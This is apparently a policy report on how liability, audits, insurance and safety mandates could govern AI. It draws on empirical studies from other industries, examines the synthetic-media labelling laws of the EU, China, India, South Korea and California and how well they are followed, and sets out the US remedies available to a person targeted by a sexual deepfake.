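A published safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Regulators can check whether the developer follows its framework and compare its plans with competitors' plans. Courts can use the framework as evidence of what care was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can influence an American negligence case. They cite a 1932 decision against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, one developer's framework could show that a precaution was affordable for another. But a company that expects plaintiffs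 to quote its promises will make fewer and vaguer ones.

An audit lets outsiders check those promises. The regulator gets a judgement that does not come from the company, and a court gets a record from the time of the decision, so jurors need not reconstruct what experts thought ten years earlier. The value of an audit depends heavily on who pays the auditors and whether they are free to offend the company. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers who cause harm should pay extra damages if they had not hired competent, independent auditors, and that directors should be personally liable if the harm was catastrophic.

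Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who report a danger. It can bring out facts that the company never wrote down or that an auditor did not know to ask about, such as a manager's decision to cancel a test. A regulator can use their reports to decide where to inspect, and employees can testify in court. But they may stay silent if they own shares in the company or see only a small part of the problem.

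Ramakrishnan doubts that extra damages alone could overcome developers' incentive to avoid learning about the risks. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check.

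Regulators and courts may need different access to the results. If everything a developer tells a regulator can become evidence against it, its lawyers will want as little as possible in writing, as companies' lawyers often did after data breaches. American aviation law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a suit for damages, although they can still gather the facts themselves. A similar rule for AI incidents would probably make developers more candid with officials, but victims would have to pay for experts to reach conclusions the government had already reached.

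## What happened in other industries when liability or regulation changed?

Legislatures and courts occasionally change the law for some firms but not for comparable ones, which lets economists estimate the effect by comparing the two groups. Researchers have used such changes to study oil wells, polluting factories, petrol stations, small aircraft and medical implants. The evidence on workplace inspections is even better, because California's safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected.

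### Bonds for oil and gas producers in Texas

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing can leak methane and contaminate groundwater unless its operator seals it. Sealing one typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Around 2000, a fifth of Texas producers had annual revenue below $27,000. A producer that small could pump a well until it ran dry, go bankrupt and leave the state to seal the "orphan well".

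In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to buy a bond from an insurer. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state had assigned. So for a year from March 2002, some producers needed a bond while similar ones did not yet. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to study the law's effects.

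Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the law took effect and about three a month afterwards. Relative to the number of sites the firms had operated, orphan wells fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter.

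The improvement came partly because the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a company's finances and safety record. The shift fits Shavell's prediction that companies unable to pay for all the harm they cause do too much of a risky activity.

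Boomhower also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, where the law did not apply, in case something else had changed in the oil industry at the same time. The results for departures and orphan wells barely changed. The result for blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, is less certain. In Texas, blowouts fell by 69% relative to the amount of drilling. When Texas is compared with Louisiana, the estimated fall is 51%, with a margin of error wide enough to include almost no fall. The blowout figures also cover the whole state, so they cannot show whether the newly bonded firms were responsible for the fall.

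The bonds did not solve the problem of orphan wells, because they were too small. In Texas, they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). It reported that the state had 6,000 abandoned wells on its list and would need $303 million to deal with them. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of sealing an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. Taxpayers cover much of the difference. In 2021 the federal government pledged $4.7 billion to help states clean up, but Mother Jones (2025) describes even that as far from enough.

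Companies can also avoid the cost of sealing a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and those that went to small firms were the least likely. A large company may sell an old well because a smaller company can run it more cheaply, or because the smaller company can go bankrupt rather than pay to seal it. The study cannot fully separate these motives, since companies choose which wells to sell and tend to sell the least valuable. But sold wells produced about as much as unsold ones, so lower running costs don't seem to be the whole explanation.

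### Parent companies and polluted land

A corporation can also limit its liability for a risky activity by placing it in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually loses only what it invested. The US Superfund law of 1980 makes owners and operators pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million, but it left unclear when a parent company counts as an operator. Federal appeals courts covering about half the country's plants held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if they could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere protected parents except in unusual cases such as fraud.

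In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court settled the matter largely in favour of parent companies, ruling that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling narrowed liability in the regions where it had been broad and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. It made these comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals.

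Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was about 17% for subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. The plants did not produce more, but they became 15–17% less likely to change their equipment or processes to reduce waste. Financially weak subsidiaries accounted for most of the extra pollution, as one would expect if parents cared less about clean-up costs that a subsidiary could not pay.

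Plants in the same regions that had no parent company did not pollute more, which makes a regional cause, such as a recession or a change in local attitudes, less likely. The data are a bigger weakness, because companies report their own emissions and pounds of waste are only a rough measure of harm. In about 85% of the records, the plant released none of the chemical into the ground, which makes any average percentage hard to interpret. Akey and Appel therefore repeated the analysis for plants already polluting the ground before the ruling, and found an increase of similar size.

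A separate federal law regulated how operating plants handled and disposed of hazardous waste throughout the period, and the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect that law. Pollution still increased once liability weakened, so the mandate evidently had not made liability unnecessary.

### Insurance for petrol station tanks

Since the late 1980s, owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States have had to show that they can pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that paid for clean-ups and charged every station the same small fee, however old its tanks were. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

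Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer asked $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to the researchers' account for the Cato Institute. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, at present value, whereas the owner would have saved nothing under the public fund.

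Between 1990–94 and 1996–2003, the annual rate of leaks and spills per 100 stations fell from 6.51 to 2.56 in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Leaks were bound to become rarer in both states, because federal standards required owners to upgrade old tanks by 1998. But if Michigan's rate had fallen only by the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have been about 3.5. The researchers estimate that Michigan's switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

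Michigan's tanks were older and leaked more to begin with, so they had more room for improvement. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Michigan ended up with a lower leak rate than Illinois. Michigan stations that stayed open throughout also removed more of their old tanks than such stations in the other two states. The researchers doubt that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because failing to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and buyers normally tested the soil before purchasing a station.

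In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also found that insurance reduced leaks from fuel tanks. They argue that compulsory insurance also makes less work for regulators than a safety mandate, because checking that a firm is insured is easier than checking its precautions.

The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* presents the comparison as one between private insurance and state inspection. But Michigan inspected 30–40% of its stations each year, about as many as Illinois, and federal tank standards applied in all three states. The evidence therefore shows that risk-based premiums work better than a flat fee when both are already in place, but not that insurers can replace inspectors and technical standards.

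### Less liability for makers of old aircraft

Reducing manufacturers' liability for small private aircraft in the United States seems to have made flying safer. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protected manufacturers from product liability suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study what happened when an aircraft's manufacturer stopped being liable for it. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

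The explanation is that owners and pilots have less reason to maintain an aircraft well or stay on the ground in bad weather if they or their families can recover money from the manufacturer after a crash. The manufacturer could do little about an aircraft it had sold decades earlier, so ending its liability did little to reduce the care it took. The finding therefore concerns the behaviour of owners and pilots. Its main limit is that it cannot show whether the prospect of lawsuits makes manufacturers design safer aircraft.

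Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, identify a second way that manufacturers' liability could cause accidents. Liability expenses in the industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, new aircraft became more expensive, and sales fell by 90%. Pilots kept flying old aircraft or built their own, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. It is less clear how much of this was due to liability, because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and high interest rates, either of which could have led people to put off buying an aircraft.

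### Lawsuits over medical implants and devices

Liability can also affect companies that neither caused the harm nor had much to gain from the product. In the early 1990s, patients with defective jaw implants sued DuPont after the implants' manufacturer went bankrupt, because the chemical company had supplied a polymer used in them. Other suppliers realized they could face huge legal costs over materials that earned them very little, and some stopped selling to implant makers.

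Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examined patents before and after this increase in suppliers' liability risk. They found a large fall in innovation in medical implants but no significant change in the suppliers' own polymer patents. The suppliers could leave one small market and keep inventing for others, so the loss fell on the companies that needed their materials, and presumably on patients. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

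The case resembles the model by Henry and colleagues, in which full liability drives out a firm that receives only a small part of a product's benefits. But the fall in patents does not show that patients were worse off, because some of the missing implants might have been dangerous rather than useful.

A later study of medical devices in general is more encouraging about liability. The industry already has a strong safety regulator in the Food and Drug Administration, whose permission American companies need to sell most higher-risk devices. Patients may also be able to sue if a device injures them. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that after lawsuits over a category of device, companies introduced fewer new products in that category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies did not slow their patenting. Litigation also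 appeared to lead them to develop safer devices.

If that last result is right, liability led to safety improvements that regulation had not, much as Shavell's argument for using both would predict. But the result doesn't show whether the gain in safety was worth the loss of new products, because data on injuries don't include patients who could have used a device that never reached the market.

Galasso and Luo also found that the number of lawsuits depended on regulation, changing substantially with the amount of public information about injuries from devices and with whether federal law took precedence over state law. The effect of public information is some of the best available evidence that a mandate to disclose incidents can change the likelihood of a lawsuit.

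### Random inspections in California

The effect of safety inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have recently had accidents, and injuries usually fall after a bad year whether or not an inspector comes. California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

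Workplaces in California that were inspected at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others. They were no more likely to cut jobs, lose sales or go out of business, according to Claims Journal's *Study: Safety Inspections Don't Hurt Businesses* (2012). Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports the researchers' estimate that random inspections across the country would save about $6 billion. This estimate assumes that workplaces elsewhere would respond as California's did.

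Californian employers must also insure their workers against injury and generally pay for injuries regardless of fault, which works much like strict liability. Since this applied to both groups, the 9.4% is the effect of inspections on top of that liability. It probably understates the effect of the whole mandate, because the uninspected workplaces had to follow the same safety rules and knew that an inspector might come.

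Most research from other places finds that inspections help, but estimates of how much vary. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* combined 12 publications and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. The plausible range was 3% to 43%, and the individual results differed so widely that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular inspection programme. The two most recent studies together showed an 11% reduction, close to the Californian figure.

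### How far the results apply to AI

Ability to pay is the best-tested of the four conditions. Damage fell when Texas made oil producers arrange money for clean-ups, and pollution rose when the Supreme Court reduced what parent companies might have to pay. Both results, from different industries, fit the theory of the judgment-proof injurer.

The evidence on how the chance of being sued affects safety seems to conflict. Companies polluted more when the Supreme Court made parents harder to sue, but aircraft crashed less when Congress made manufacturers harder to sue. The likely reason is that a parent company could prevent harm at any time by paying for cleaner equipment at its subsidiary's plant, whereas an aircraft manufacturer had lost control of its product many years before. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is more like the parent company, because it can change or withdraw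 the model whenever it likes. One that lets people download the model is closer to the aircraft manufacturer, except that it could have foreseen this loss of control and taken more care before the release.

The tank and workplace studies bear on information asymmetry, but in both settings outsiders could learn what they needed to know. An insurer could ask how old a tank was, and an inspector could see an unguarded machine. Neither has a comparably reliable sign that a frontier model is dangerous. Diffuse harm is the condition with the least evidence. Pollution from toxic sites can affect thousands of people, but under the Superfund law a federal agency pursues the polluter, so the studies don't show what happens when each victim has to decide whether a small loss is worth a lawsuit.

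These industries also had hazards that engineers understood and harms that officials could count. Texas could base the size of a bond on the cost of sealing a well, even if it set the amount too low, but nobody knows what a catastrophe caused by AI would cost. The results probably apply best to small companies that sell voice-cloning or image-generating software, because there are many of them, some could not pay for the harm they might cause, and fraud and fake intimate images are familiar harms.

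Even a good policy for frontier developers might not visibly change the incident statistics. Boomhower had data on more than 8,000 oil producers, and Levine and colleagues needed 818 workplaces to detect a fall of 9.4%. If five frontier developers together caused 20 serious incidents a year and a new law prevented a tenth of them, the count would fall by two, but chance alone would typically move it by four or five.

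## What do labelling mandates for synthetic media require, and are they followed?

Companies that sell image, video and voice generators now face safety mandates in the European Union, China, India, South Korea and California. The laws contain two duties. Machine-readable marking requires the company behind a generator to put a hidden signal in its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Visible labelling requires somebody, usually the publisher or the platform, to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. Liability would work badly here because a fake that merely misleads its viewers is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

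### How an image loses its label

An image can lose its mark or go unlabelled at several points between the generator and the viewer. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street, checked the files for marks and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

ChatGPT's image carried two kinds of mark, metadata and a watermark. The metadata was a record stored in the file alongside the picture. It followed an industry standard called C2PA, which adds a cryptographic signature so that software can check that the record is accurate. The watermark was a pattern in the picture itself, too faint to see. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a detector looks for this pattern and calculates how likely it is to appear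 by chance in an unmarked file. Anyone can delete metadata, but removing a watermark means altering the content. Images, audio and video have room for a strong watermark, but text has less and computer code less still.

The researchers posted the ChatGPT image on TikTok, which says it reads C2PA metadata. A day later the image had no label there, although Instagram and X had labelled it. Files the researchers downloaded again from the platforms had mostly lost their metadata, but OpenAI's and Google's own tools could still find the companies' watermarks. If someone reposts a copy that has lost its metadata, a site that reads only metadata will not detect that it is AI-generated.

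Synthetic media can also lose its marking, or never receive it, before it is uploaded. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, and someone who runs an open model on a private computer can often switch the marking off. Viewers may also miss the labels that platforms do apply. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of Instagram's AI labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

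These losses compound. If 90% of AI images carried a mark, half of those still had it when they were posted, and platforms labelled 65% of the images that still had one, only 29% of all AI images would end up with a label.

### Five laws compared

| Law and start date | Who must act | What they must do | Main exemptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by older systems) | Companies that provide generators; organisations and professionals who use them | Providers mark audio, images, video and text. Professional users visibly label deepfakes and some text on public affairs | Standard editing; private individuals need not label; lighter labels for obvious art and satire | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
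| China's labelling measures: 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users who post | Visible labels on content that could mislead, and hidden labels in the file | A service may supply an unlabelled copy to a user who accepts the duty to label it | Set by existing internet and data laws |
| India's amended IT rules: 20 February 2026 | Online intermediaries, including services that generate content | Prominent labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata on realistic audio and visuals. Large platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content and check their answers | Routine editing, accessibility tools and good-faith educational material | Loss of immunity for users' content |
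| South Korea's AI Basic Act: 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Tell users that output is AI-generated, and clearly label realistic images, audio and video | People who merely use AI; less intrusive labels for art | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's AI Transparency Act: 2 August 2026 (large platforms from 2027, cameras from 2028) | Providers of generators with over a million monthly users | Hide a mark in images, audio and video, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector | Text; smaller generators; films, television and video games | $5,000 per violation per day |

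In the EU, a provider that puts a hidden mark in synthetic content must also make sure that people who see the content have a way to detect the mark, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The duty extends to open-source systems, but not to a bare model that somebody else builds into a system.

Visible labels are required on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. The Commission reads "deepfake" broadly, to include subjects that don't exist but plausibly could. A convincing photograph of an invented politician therefore counts, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is can also count, but correcting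 the colours of a real photograph normally doesn't.

Many cases fall between content that is clearly AI-generated and content that clearly is not. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) gives the examples of beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps, and argues that the legal test should be whether AI materially changed what the content conveys. This is harder to judge than whether AI was used, and the person publishing the content has to judge it first.

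Article 50 does not require labels from two groups that matter a great deal on social media: private individuals who make deepfakes for personal purposes, even if they post them publicly, and platforms that only host other people's content. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public security and people's rights. It lists prominent deepfake labels as one way to do this, but does not make them compulsory.

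China's measures cover more of the steps between generating content and viewing it. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes one of the scandals that preceded them, in which videos imitating the voice of the businessman Lei Jun drew over 120 million views. The rules, available in English as ETO AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. An accompanying technical standard sets the format, position, colour and clarity of the visible label, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Platforms must check uploaded files for a hidden label and warn viewers if they find one or otherwise suspect that AI made the content.

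India enforces its labelling mandate through liability. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose the legal immunity that normally protects it from claims over its users' posts. That threat may be large for a platform with many potential claimants, but only if some of them would sue.

California gives users more choice, since providers must always add the hidden mark but only have to offer the visible label. The state also requires platforms to show users where content came from and camera makers to offer to record the origin of genuine photographs, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026).

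### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record with labelling mandates. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The regulator is evidently enforcing the rules, but these figures don't measure what share of AI content is labelled, which would require a count of the unlabelled posts still online.

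It is too early to judge the South Korean or EU law by its penalties. South Korea promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the EU's marking duty has covered older generators only since the grace period ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Companies have at least promised to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to its voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling as of 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories can use the code to show that they obey the law, while other companies have to explain their own methods and may face more requests for information.

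Officials can check marking more easily than visible labelling. An inspector can generate a file and look for the mark, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did. To enforce visible labels, the inspector must find an unlabelled deepfake, show that AI made it, and establish that whoever published it was acting in a professional capacity. Shavell observed that regulators do best with easily checked standards, so marking suits regulation better than visible labelling does.

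### How many generators mark their output?

Nine of the ten tools in the September test put a machine-readable mark in their files. The tenth, Luma, added only a visible watermark. Earlier research by three of the same authors found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of 50 widely used image generators.

Marking may have become more common since then, but the smaller sample also consisted of tools from well-known companies. A few large generators probably produce most AI images, so most images could carry a mark even if most generators add none. Marks would still do little to prevent deception if people who want to deceive choose generators that don't add them.

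Cooperation among large developers should make the marks more useful, because a platform needs fewer detectors if several generators share a watermark. Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its partners on SynthID, its watermarking technology (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

### How often do platforms label deepfakes?

In the September test, platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. Excluding the seven uploads from Luma, which had no machine-readable mark, platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%. They labelled every upload from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not, even though those files carried more kinds of mark than any other tool's.

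Labelling was worse on real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms using 15 keywords on subjects such as war, floods and politics, and five about AI. They examined a random 500 by hand, applying the Commission's definition of a deepfake. Of the 400 posts found with the non-AI keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

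The sample included only 43 deepfakes, so by chance alone the true rate for posts of this kind could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers also classed a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs carried an AI label from the platform. These data don't show whether platforms label the best fakes more or less often than clumsier ones.

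The audit is useful as evidence of how often viewers see a label and as a baseline for later audits, but its 33% figure does not measure compliance with the AI Act either. Although the researchers collected the posts in late August 2026, after the EU's duties had begun, some dated back to 2023, and the EU does not require labels on deepfakes made before 2 August 2026. They ran the upload test on 21 September, during the grace period for older generators. Many of the people who posted the deepfakes were probably private individuals with no duty to label them.

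Labelling of uploads appears to have improved. In an earlier test that the audit cites, the publication Indicator found that Instagram labelled 14% of AI uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different generators, so the comparison is rough. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and the YouTube posts in the audit were labelled much more often if they were uploaded from July onwards.

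Platforms may also remove synthetic media instead of labelling it. Sekwenz examined 153 million explanations of moderation decisions that platforms had filed in an EU database under "synthetic media". About 85% involved removing content, and fewer than 1% involved a label. But platforms don't necessarily report every label in the database, and the filings don't show whether they removed the content because it was synthetic or because it broke other rules, such as those against spam or pornography.

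### Do labels change what people believe?

Viewers can believe a label and still be influenced by the fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and warned some of them that it was fake. Many who accepted the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several other experiments with more encouraging results, in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. But they also cite evidence that labels can make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, and can make misleading AI content more believable when it has no label. A viewer who is used to seeing labels on fakes may take a missing label as a sign that the content is real.

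Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured a similar effect for news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When no headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, participants were willing to share 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without warnings.

If the same rates applied to deepfakes, labelling fewer than 30% of them would increase total sharing. At the 33% the audit found, labels would reduce sharing only from 30% to 29.4%. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people who seldom see labels have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. A warning that a headline is false is also stronger than a notice that AI made a picture. Still, a mandate that produces patchy labelling could achieve much less than the number of labels suggests.

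Labelling genuine content may help. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, willingness to share unlabelled false headlines fell to 27%, below the level when no headlines had labels. For photographs, the equivalent would be a signed record from the camera, which California's law will require manufacturers to offer. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing record is grounds for suspicion only if genuine content normally has one.

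Labels can also discourage honesty. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people engage less with content with an AI label, so creators who depend on views have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Sekwenz adds that politicians may dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated.

Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) compiled a dataset of 409 laws, proposals and policies on false and harmful information. They note in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* that disclosure may not directly reduce the spread of falsehoods, since governments introduced it largely to educate the public. They add that laws requiring creators and platforms to disclose their part in producing synthetic content could help courts assess who is responsible for harm. Marking could therefore make lawsuits more likely, provided the mark stays on the content.

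### Does the mandate assume that everything is detectable?

In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that the EU wrongly treats several different problems as one technical problem. Article 50 of the AI Act requires marks on both holiday pictures and forged speeches, whatever the risk. People who intend the most harm can strip the mark or use a generator that never adds one, and producing a fake takes far fewer resources than detecting it.

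Making detectors public can help forgers, who can alter an image slightly, run it through the detector, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. The EU's code nevertheless requires companies to offer everyone free detectors for images, audio and video, and allows restricted access only for some watermarks in text. Friedl suggests giving verified users, such as those who check high-stakes content, more access than the general public. He also thinks large AI companies should share responsibility for forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation in files that carry no mark. Under his proposal, a permanent forum led by a regulator would make decisions about such tools, and AI companies, platforms and researchers would have to take part.

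The law requires less than this criticism may suggest. Providers must make their marks effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. Friedl also approves of the code's requirements for two layers of marking and for continual testing. These points support the companies' legal position more than the policy, because the rules still can't stop a forger who finds a generator that doesn't mark its output.

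A better defence of the mandates is that most people who post AI content upload the generator's file unchanged. The test results suggest that platforms could label nearly all such files if they read every standard mark. Labels would help someone who might otherwise mistake an AI picture of a flood for news, but they would do little against a professional fraud or a planned attempt to disrupt an election, where a single fake may do much more harm.

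Susser and colleagues defend watermarks on different grounds, comparing them to testing wastewater for a disease, which measures how far an infection has spread without diagnosing anyone. Suppose a music service detects a watermark in 14% of new songs, and knows that its detector catches 70% of watermarked songs and almost never flags others. It can then estimate that 20% of new songs carry a watermark, without being sure about each song. The service, and perhaps a regulator, could use such estimates to see how quickly AI music is displacing human musicians. The estimates would undercount AI songs if many came from generators that don't add watermarks, and would miss a shift towards those generators.

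Forensic detectors could cover some of that gap, but they make mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would mislabel a million out of every 100 million. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its own detection system applied, but not those based on more reliable signals such as C2PA metadata. Honest creators can therefore correct false labels, though dishonest ones can presumably remove accurate labels too.

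### Why a label does little against intimate deepfakes

A label can correct a viewer's false belief, but an intimate deepfake harms the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Classmates or colleagues can still pass it around, and the victim has to face them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such material as sexual violence and cites harm to victims' dignity, privacy and mental health. The EU has therefore separately banned AI tools that make it.

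The exemption for private individuals further weakens the visible label. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate for personal reasons and posts it has no duty under Article 50 to label it, although other laws may make the act a crime.

Hidden marks could help the victim of a fake image prove where it came from. According to Sekwenz, a draft of the EU's code encouraged providers to record the AI system, the company behind it and the time of generation. With that information, a victim or the police could ask the company for its logs and perhaps identify the user. But the makers of "nudification" apps have little reason to record it, and the user can remove the metadata.

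Labels and age limits also leave the image online. X had age-restricted four sexual deepfakes in the audit's sample, and all four were still online two to four weeks after the researchers collected them. The audit does not establish whether anyone shown in them had objected. Someone who objects needs the platform to remove the image and stop new copies from appearing, which marking and labelling rules do not require.

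## What can a person do after a deepfake of them has spread?

Suppose an anonymous account posts a sexual deepfake of Anna, an American teacher, on a social network. She can ask the platform to remove it, complain to a regulator if the platform does nothing, report a crime, or sue. Asking for removal is the only quick option, but it won't get her any compensation.

### Asking the platform to remove the image

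The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images published without consent. The person shown must send a signed, written request that identifies the image, says they believe in good faith that it was published without consent, and gives their contact details. They do not have to know who posted it, prove that it harmed them or hire a lawyer. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

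Suppose the number of people viewing the image halves every 12 hours. About 94% of all the views could then happen before the two-day deadline, even if Anna sent her request the minute the image appeared.

A victim will probably need to send more than one removal request, because a cropped copy is not identical to the original and each website handles its own requests. In advice that the Hays Post (2026) reprinted, the FTC points victims to StopNCII.org, a free service that makes a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can find copies of it.

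The duty covers only intimate images. A fake recording of Anna shouting racist abuse at a pupil might get her fired, but the Act would not require a platform to remove it.

### Complaining to the Federal Trade Commission

If the platform misses the deadline, Anna can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). She only has to show that she made a valid request and the platform did not act on it. The site also takes complaints about platforms that offer no way to request removal (FTC, 2026). But the Act sets no deadline for the FTC to respond. Any penalty goes to the government, and the Act does not let Anna sue the platform herself.

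The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If the FTC penalised one in 100 missed deadlines at that rate, a platform would expect to pay about $530 for each request it ignored, probably far more than the cost of reviewing one. This gives a large company a good reason to comply, but it is much less of a threat to a website with a hidden owner and no American assets.

Shortly before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. In the letters, the FTC objected that these companies appeared to have no removal process, not that they offered the tools.

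The FTC does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform as of early December 2026. This could mean that platforms are complying or that enforcement is slow. Figures on how many requests platforms receive and how many they meet on time would help settle the question.

### Reporting a crime

The Take It Down Act also made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes. The ban took effect in May 2025, a year before the removal duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

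In Anna's case, prosecutors would have to prove that someone knowingly published the image without her consent, and either intended to harm her or did harm her. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. The fake must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. The offence excludes anything she voluntarily exposed in public and any matter of public concern.

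The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Threatening to publish such a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor. Making the image and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

If the publisher is convicted, the court must order restitution, which can cover losses such as therapy bills and lost wages. But Anna cannot make prosecutors pursue the case, and a trial could take a year or more.

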